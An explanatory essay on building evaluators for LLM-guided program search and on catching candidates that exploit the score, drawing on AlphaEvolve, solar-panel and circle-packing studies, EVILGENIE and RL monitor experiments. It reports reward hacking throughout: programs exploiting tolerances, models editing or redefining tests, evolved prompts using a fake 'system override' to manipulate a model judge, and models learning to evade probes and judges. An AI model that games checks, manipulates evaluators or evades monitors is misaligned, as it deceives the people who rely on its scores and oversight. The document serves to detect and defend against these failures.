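The evaluator can remove the advantage by shrinking every circle by ε before adding up the radii. Any packing that passed the tolerant check then satisfies the exact conditions. This lowers the sum by 26ε, so the designer should make ε as small as rounding error allows.

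For a problem about stacking blocks over the edge of a table, Georgiev and colleagues' scoring code used a tolerance to make one condition stricter and another more lenient. The stack's centre of gravity had to be behind the edge by more than the tolerance, while the requirement that the blocks above each block balance on it allowed an error of up to one tolerance. AlphaEvolve's program placed the stack exactly two tolerances back, just enough to meet the strict condition safely. It didn't exploit the lenient one, although the best stack is exactly at the limit of balance, where rounding alone could cause a rejection.

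#### Exact arithmetic and guaranteed bounds

Rational arithmetic avoids rounding by storing numbers as fractions, so one third stays exact. Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast verifier that used rounded numbers with a slower one that used fractions. A search can use the fast verifier to discard poor candidates and the exact one to decide whether a promising candidate is valid.

In some problems, a theorem guarantees that an exact solution exists once the numerical error is small enough. The kissing-number problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. Georgiev and colleagues added up all the overlaps and accepted a total below about 10⁻²⁰, because they could then prove that an exact arrangement exists. The centres of unit spheres must be at least 2 apart, and double-precision numbers just below 2 are spaced about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so measuring overlaps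 that small takes extra digits.

In another problem, the researchers were looking for sets of points with no convex polygon of a given size. Rounding can make it unclear whether three points lie on a line, so they excluded uncertain cases by giving a score of minus infinity to any set with two points too close together or three points that formed too small a triangle.

They also searched for the largest solid that can pass through a corridor with two turns. Standard geometry libraries accumulated errors over thousands of small movements, so the team divided the solid into cells and counted only those that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. Their best solid has an estimated volume of 1.84 and a guaranteed minimum of 1.81. Inaccuracy in the calculation can only lower the guaranteed figure, so the search cannot gain from it.

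### Fixed tests and fresh ones

Even a perfect measurement covers only the cases the evaluator tests. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve on a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, in which the number of rectangles needed depends on the size n of a square grid. They told the model that its program had to work for every n, but tested only values of n that were perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all perfect squares. They plotted one program's results for other sizes, where it performed inconsistently.

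Only 45 of the whole numbers up to 2,025 are perfect squares, so the tests left out about 98% of the cases that the prompt asked for. The researchers knew this and describe testing all n as a natural next experiment. A designer who saw only the scores would have thought the problem was solved.

Cheng and colleagues saw a similar effect in cloud scheduling. When the evaluator used a single pattern of machine availability, the evolved programs did worse on unseen patterns. Varied test data reduced the problem. The researchers also suggest a separate validation set and a penalty on program length to discourage long lists of hard-coded answers.

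Google Cloud recommends deterministic evaluation with fixed random seeds. This prevents a candidate from winning through a lucky draw, but Ofria's organisms evolved to recognise unchanging inputs. The designer can mostly avoid both problems by giving all candidates in a generation the same inputs and changing them for the next. Scores from different generations are then not comparable, so the search has to retest its stored programs on the new inputs. Where that takes too much computation, the designer can keep the inputs fixed and reserve a separate set for testing the winners, as Google Cloud also advises.

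### Requirements that no check can settle

Some requirements have no complete check. Cheng and colleagues give the example of rewriting a database query to run faster. The new query must return the same results as the old one on every possible database, and no program can decide this for all queries.

The designer can still test both queries on a hundred sample databases. If the results ever differ, the rewrite is wrong and the search can safely reject it. But if they always agree, the rewrite may be wrong on a database that wasn't tested. Even a test that passes only one bad candidate in a thousand will let through about ten out of 10,000 bad candidates, and one of those may have the highest score.

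A stricter condition that guarantees the requirement is met would be better. For example, the search could build new queries using only rewriting rules proved safe. It would miss many correct rewrites but could not produce a wrong one, as long as the proofs and their implementation were sound. Turning the gate into a penalty wouldn't help, since the penalty would depend on the same test.

Another option is to require a proof. AlphaEvolve searched spaces with finitely many points for small sets that contain a line in every direction. The evaluator could test each construction only for particular sizes of space. For a three-dimensional construction, an AI system called Deep Think wrote a general proof, and another, AlphaProof, translated it into Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The four-dimensional proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand.

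#### Language models as judges

A designer might instead ask a language model whether a candidate meets a requirement that is hard to code, such as being easy to read. This is risky because the candidate can influence the model's answer. Georgiev and colleagues saw this happen in two experiments in which evolved programs could send questions to a language model.

In the first, a program had to identify a hidden mathematical function, partly by questioning a model that had access to it and instructions never to reveal it. AlphaEvolve found questions that made the model reveal it by accident, for instance by repeating the formula while explaining whether the function was periodic. After that, the best programs improved mainly by getting the model to reveal the function sooner. The researchers restricted the answers to "yes" and "no", and counted anything else as "yes". This seemed to work better,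 but the model still answered many of the harder questions wrongly.

The second experiment was a logic puzzle with three guards, played by language models, who lie or tell the truth according to fixed rules. The program had to find the door that hides $110. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that always works with perfectly logical guards, but it earned only $83 on average because the models misunderstood the question. Clearer wording raised this to $94. The search then produced a manipulative message that earned the full $110 by telling the guard that a system override required it to tell the truth.

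Both experiments used very cheap models, and stronger ones might be harder to manipulate. But a search can try thousands of wordings, and only one has to work. If a language model has to judge, it should receive as little of the candidate's text as possible and choose its answer from a short fixed list. Its approval is a reason to examine the candidate more closely, but a person still has to decide whether to accept it.

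One fitter must be able to lift the bracket into place. Limits on mass and length work well as hard constraints and exclude many unsuitable designs, but a design that meets both could still be too awkward to lift. The surest way to check is to make a mock-up and ask a fitter to carry it up the ladder.

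## Watching a run and dealing with candidates that exploit the score

Even a careful check can miss an exploit, and a designer who waits until the end of a run may find that most of the population descends from a candidate that used one. Reviewing the evaluator beforehand helps but is not enough. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes a critique agent, a language model with a list of known exploits, that reviewed AlphaEvolve experiments during set-up. It caught many common problems, but new exploits often emerged during the runs. For example, one program defined its own kind of list and changed what "length" meant.

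### What to record

For each candidate, the log should contain the score before any penalty, the violation of each constraint, the result of each test, the parents, and the design or source code. Suppose the bracket search, which subtracts 5 kilonewtons per excess kilogram, produces two brackets with a final score of 42. One weighs 9.8 kg and holds 42 kilonewtons. The other is bracket B, which holds 52 kilonewtons and loses 10 for being 2 kg too heavy. A log with only final scores would not show this difference.

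The share of invalid candidates among the top twenty shows whether a penalty is working, especially when compared with the share among all new candidates. If half of all new brackets are overweight but only one of the top twenty is, selection is removing overweight brackets. If eighteen of the top twenty are overweight, selection favours them and the penalty weight is probably too low. The designer should check this every few generations, because an invalid candidate that scores well can spread quickly.

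This share leaves out any exploit that fools the check, so the designer has to look for other signs.

A sudden jump in the best score is the most obvious sign that a candidate may be exploiting the score. In Ishibashi and colleagues' circle-packing runs, false scores above 10^10 stood out because good packings score about 2.6. For the runs without hack detection, the researchers discarded every score above 3 before reporting the best result. Such a limit takes almost no work to apply, but it would have let through a false score of 2.7. Legitimate improvements can also cause jumps, so a jump is a reason to read the candidate's code, preferably before the candidate has descendants.

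A score that levels off early can also be a sign that candidates are exploiting it. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes language models that learn to write and improve machine-learning programs. On difficult tasks, the reward quickly stopped rising at a very low level. The developers found that the models were exploiting the scoring, for instance by shuffling the sample answer file that came with a task and submitting it. A shuffled file presumably earned a small reward for having the right format, which would be more than a program that crashed would earn.

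Held-out tests, which play no part in selection, show whether a rising score reflects real improvement. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes an AlphaEvolve search for better probes, which are small classifiers applied to a language model's internal activity. The evolved programs improved less on the test metrics than expected from their search scores, and the researchers list unintentional reward hacking among the problems they encountered.

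It also helps to test candidates under conditions that the search did not use. One rule from CacheCraft scored 85.5 when it discarded 12% of a language model's stored data, the setting used in the search. When Poudel and colleagues tried other settings, it fell roughly 20 points behind existing methods at 25% and 40 points behind at 83%. The rule had not exploited any fault, but its search score did not reflect this weakness.

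Held-out results stop being independent once the designer uses them to choose a winner. Suppose 100 programs are equally good, and their held-out scores have random errors with a standard deviation of one point. The highest score will be about 2.5 points above its program's true quality on average. The winner therefore needs a further test on data that nobody has used for selection.

### The solar-panel study

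In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) went through several rounds of running the search, finding exploits in the results and repairing the evaluator. They wanted a three-dimensional arrangement of solar panels that collects more energy in a day than a flat panel. Flat panels do badly when the sun is low. At 7 am on the summer solstice in Boston, a horizontal panel captures only about a third of the available direct sunlight.

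The search system, ERA, has a language model rewrite a program that outputs the corner coordinates of triangular panels. It arranges candidates in a tree instead of a population but, like program evolution, uses their scores to guide the search. The evaluator simulates one day in six-minute steps. At each step, it traces lines from many points on the panels towards the sun, checks whether another panel blocks them, and adds up the energy.

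#### Floating panels and slivers

The first search found designs about four times as efficient as a flat plate. Some of their panels hung unsupported in mid-air, which let light pass underneath. The evaluator had no rule requiring panels to be supported.

Antigravity, Google's coding agent, identified the problem and proposed a test. The test starts with the triangles that touch the ground and works outwards through shared corners. In outline:

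```
reached = triangles that touch the ground
repeat until nothing changes:
    add every triangle that shares a corner with one in reached
floating = total number of triangles - size of reached
```

The evaluator strongly penalised any design with a floating triangle. A gate could have used the same count of floating triangles to reject these designs, and the search would still have had valid parents because it started from earlier designs such as the flat panel. Brenner and colleagues don't give the size of the penalty. If "four times as efficient" means four times the daily energy, the penalty had to exceed about 1,700 milliwatt-hours to rank the floating design below the best valid one they eventually found.

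The test is also weaker than the requirement. A heavy panel that hangs from the rest of the structure by one corner would pass.

After this patch, the search again found high-scoring designs, which contained slivers less than a millimetre wide and panels stacked almost on top of one another. The simulator traces light at separate points and with limited numerical precision, so it did not treat some of these panels as solid. Light passed straight through them, and several panels could collect the same sunlight. The researchers added penalties for overlapping panels.

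ERA also pushed panels outside the permitted box, where they escaped the shadows. The evaluator gave these designs a score of 0.0, and the prompt to the language model included this rule. No design can collect negative energy, so a design outside the box could never beat a valid one that collected any. A floating design could still beat a valid one if its gain exceeded its penalty.

#### The valid designs

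With the patches in place, the researchers searched under three limits on total panel area. The open cube in the table is a human design from 2012.

| Design | Area limit (flat panel = 1) | Daily energy (mWh) | Relative to flat panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat panel | 1 | 1,012.3 | 1.00 |
| High table | 3 | 2,011.8 | 1.99 |
| Open cube | 5 | 2,265.3 | 2.24 |
| South-facing cavity | 5 | 2,330.5 | 2.30 |
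| Tilted waffle | 20 | 2,314.1 | 2.29 |

The best valid design, an open cavity with a dividing wall, collected 2.3 times as much energy as the flat panel, well short of the fourfold figure. It collected 2.9% more than the open cube. The high table used 40% less panel area than the cube and collected 89% as much energy, which may be the more useful result.

The search with the looser limit of 20 must have missed at least one better design, because any design that satisfies the limit of 5 also satisfies the limit of 20. Brenner and colleagues instead suggest that the tilted waffle's slightly lower yield indicates a physical limit.

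The cavity's lead over the cube is small enough that a remaining simulator error could explain it. Re-evaluating both designs with much finer ray tracing would test this, and building small models would test the simulator itself.

The researchers started a new search after each patch. A designer who continues the old run has to rescore every stored candidate with the new evaluator, or the exploit will keep its record score and keep producing offspring. Each exploit is also worth saving as a test case for every later version of the evaluator.

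### Automated reviewers

Most exploits in evolved programs are harder for a person to spot than a floating panel in a picture, and a run may produce thousands of programs, so researchers have tried to automate the review.

#### A second agent in circle packing

Vesper, a system by Ishibashi and colleagues, has a second agent read each circle-packing program after the evaluator has scored it. If the agent decides that the program exploits the evaluator, Vesper bars the program from becoming a parent.

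When the stronger of two language models, gpt-5.2-codex, wrote the programs, the reviewer flagged an average of 7.8% of them in one configuration. It flagged 16.6% in another, where the agents could look up earlier attempts. With the weaker gpt-5.1-codex-mini, it flagged none in either configuration.

These are counts of flags, and the weaker model did all the reviewing, so the true rates may differ. But the scores support the contrast, because only the stronger model produced impossible scores when the reviewer was switched off. The weaker model's best score stayed below 2.636, a plausible value for a real packing.

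The reviewer did not improve the best valid packing. With the stronger model, the best valid score without the reviewer was 2.63599 in both configurations; adding the reviewer gave the same score in one and 2.63110 in the other. With the weaker model, results were worse with the reviewer in both configurations. Ishibashi and colleagues attribute this to the fixed token budget, because reviews leave fewer tokens for writing programs. But the weaker model wrote only 3% to 8% fewer programs with the reviewer, and each configuration had two runs, so chance may explain much of the difference.

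The comparison also favors the runs without a reviewer. The researchers could remove the false scores afterwards because they knew that no score above 3 was plausible. On many tasks, nobody knows what the highest plausible score is.

#### Hidden tests, file edits and model judges

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting exploits by coding agents that were not part of an evolutionary search. Each agent had ten minutes to solve a programming problem in a folder that also held most of the test cases and the script that ran them, so it could copy the answers or edit the tests. People then reviewed the submissions that an automated method had flagged.

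| Method | What it found | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones; 7 were reward hacks and 3 were shortcuts | The other 4 were honest mistakes, such as slow code |
| Detecting edits to test files | One edited script and five deletions | None of these changes helped a submission to pass |
| GPT-5 as judge, on two of the three agents | 10 of the 12 known reward hacks | 3 false alarms |

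A "shortcut" here is a program that passes many of the tests without solving the general problem, for example by printing 0 for every large input. Three shortcuts also passed the hidden tests. The researchers had drawn the hidden tests at random from the original set, so both groups of tests had the same gaps. A designer who wants hidden tests to catch more shortcuts can write them separately.

Most of the judge's errors came from nine ambiguous problems, where the tests rejected some correct answers or contradicted the instructions. On the other 145 problems, GPT-5 missed no known hack and raised one false alarm. But a hack that no method detected would count as an honest solution, and twelve cases are too few to rank the better judges. Gabor and colleagues think hacks are probably easier to detect in short contest programs than in large codebases.

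They found no general link between hacking and capability like the one Ishibashi and colleagues propose. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, those that solved more problems hacked less often. Gabor and colleagues caution that better models may hack on harder tasks instead.

Small error rates matter more in a long search. Suppose 100 of 10,000 programs are exploits, and a judge misses one exploit in six and wrongly flags 1% of honest programs, as GPT-5 did here. The judge will flag about 83 exploits and 99 honest programs, and about 17 exploits will remain. If one of those has the top score, selection will copy it, and the judge will probably miss its descendants for the same reason it missed the original. A person should therefore read the leading program occasionally, even if no method has flagged it.

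### Excluding a flagged candidate or lowering its score

Vesper excludes flagged programs, but a search could instead subtract points from them. The most direct comparison of the two comes from reinforcement learning.

*Steering RL Training* describes training a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to solve programming problems. The model earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for using the right format. Its answers could redefine the function that ran the tests, so that any solution passed. Without intervention, the model found this loophole within about 100 training steps and eventually exploited it in 79% of its answers.

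The researchers then added a monitor to flag suspicious answers. They either subtracted 3 points from a flagged answer's score (penalising) or left the answer out of the training update (screening). They ran each combination three times.

Penalising prevented more hacking than screening did. With a perfectly accurate monitor, the final hacking rate was about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with screening. When the monitor was a probe, one of the three screened runs learned the exploit and none of the penalised runs did. When the monitor was a language-model judge that was right only about half the time during training, two of the three screened runs learned the exploit, but penalties still gave some protection.

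Inaccurate monitors also made the model worse at solving problems, because they flagged good answers. This harm was slightly greater with penalties, and at the same monitor accuracy the screened models scored about 2 percentage points higher.

#### How errors in the monitor weaken both methods

One penalised run failed although its monitor was 90% accurate. An exploit earned 0.5 points if the monitor caught it and 3.5 if it didn't, so the average was

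0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An ordinary wrong answer earned 0.5, so training still favoured the exploit over a failed attempt. A penalty of 4 would have lowered the average to −0.1. In general, if the monitor catches a share c of exploits, the penalty has to exceed the points an exploit gains over a wrong answer, divided by c. Here that is 3/0.9, or about 3.3.

Screening failed for a different reason. An inaccurate monitor removed more than half of the answers, and the exploits it missed made up much of what was left. Even with perfect screening, attempts to replace the test function became more common, because the attempts that didn't lead to a successful hack stayed in the training data.

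Three runs per combination is very few, and a larger follow-up was less encouraging. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained the same model ten times in each setting, for twice as many steps. When they penalised answers flagged by an ordinary probe or judge, most runs still learned to hack. Stronger penalties suppressed hacking better but were more likely to teach the model to evade the monitor. In one strong setting, 40% of runs ended up giving almost no correct answers.

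Screening stopped the model from changing its internal activity to evade the probe, although in some runs the model still found exploits that the probe had never recognised. Screening brought no benefit with judges. Wong and colleagues recommend screening when a probe is used, so the larger experiment does not support a general preference for penalties.

The follow-up also shows how a judge can lose its accuracy. An explanation followed the code in 5% of exploits without a judge and in 29% with one, and these explanations made the judge slightly more likely to miss the exploit. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and that of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers. A second language model may therefore add less protection than its accuracy when tested separately suggests.

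#### What differs in evolution

In reinforcement learning, a penalty changes the model that writes the answers, making similar answers less likely in future. Most program evolution leaves the language model unchanged. A low score or exclusion can keep an exploit from becoming a parent, but neither trains the model to stop writing it. If 1% of the variations on a program without the exploit contain it, about 1% will still contain it 5,000 variations later.

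Evolution also lacks the averaging in the penalty calculation. Training responds to the average reward for an exploit, so a heavy penalty on nine detected copies can outweigh the reward for one the monitor missed. Selection compares individual candidates, so the missed copy keeps its full score however many points the others lose.

Penalising therefore lacks its main advantage in such a search, and a flagged candidate can still win if its gain exceeds the penalty, so exclusion is the better default. Exclusion does lose some legitimate candidates to false alarms. Losing one in a hundred at random does little harm, but a judge that rejects every program of an unfamiliar kind keeps the search from exploring that kind. The designer can keep flagged programs on a separate list and let them produce offspring only after a person or a more reliable check has cleared them.

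Excluding candidates that exploit the score may also help when prompts include earlier programs as examples, because it avoids giving the model an exploit to imitate. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that filtering hacked examples out of a model's initial training data kept hacking near zero throughout later reinforcement learning. Larger penalties during reinforcement learning reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. On two other sets of programming problems, the hacking rate fell from 38% to 15% and from 14% to 3%. Removing an exploit from the prompts is only loosely similar to filtering training data, since a prompt doesn't retrain the model.

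Some systems do train the model that writes the variations, and the reinforcement-learning results apply more directly to them. *Frontis-MA1* describes training in which a judge reads each program before it can run. If the judge detects a hack, the program never runs and gets a reward of −0.5, while rewards for working programs range from 0 to 1.

If the designer discovers an exploit late in a run, they also have to deal with the descendants of the candidates that used it. They can find these descendants through the record of parents and retest them with the corrected evaluator. Some may have lost the exploit and become useful designs.

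### Keeping a varied population

A varied population may still contain solutions that don't exploit the score, even after a candidate that does exploit it ranks first. Quality-diversity algorithms aim for this variety. One of them, MAP-Elites, divides possible behaviours or designs into cells and keeps the best candidate in each. If the bracket search used cells based on mass, bracket A at 9.5 kg would not compete with bracket B at 12 kg. A designer who had forgotten the mass limit could still find A when the run ended.

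Researchers tested this idea in 2023 with simulated agents in two small grid worlds. In one, an agent earned points for pushing a diamond into a goal area and lost points for pushing rocks there, but it could visit squares that reversed the rewards. In the other, it had to water tomato plants, but standing on a certain square made every plant look watered. A hidden score, not used for selection, counted only the points earned as intended.

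An ordinary evolutionary algorithm that selected for reward kept no agent with a high hidden score in any of its ten runs. MAP-Elites and another quality-diversity algorithm kept the intended solution to the diamond task in all ten, although their populations also contained many agents that cheated.

The tomato task was harder because cheating was easy. Both algorithms kept some honest agents when the researchers defined variety by the number of plants watered and squares visited. When they defined it by the agent's moves alone, neither algorithm kept any agent with a high hidden score. Agents can take many routes to the same cheating square, so a population can look varied and still consist mostly of agents that cheat.

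Diversity also doesn't show which candidates are honest. The researchers found an honest agent by going down the final population in order of reward and discarding each cheat. This took far less computation than running the search again, but they used the hidden score to recognise the cheats. In a real search, the designer would need another way to recognise them.

A search that keeps varied candidates can also exploit its evaluator. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a MAP-Elites search by Samvelyan and colleagues for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. A second model scored how likely each answer was to be unsafe. The search found prompts so unusual that the scoring model misclassified safe answers as unsafe, and the search then favoured those prompts. Samvelyan and colleagues replaced the scoring model with a judge that compared answers with each other, which proved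 harder to exploit.
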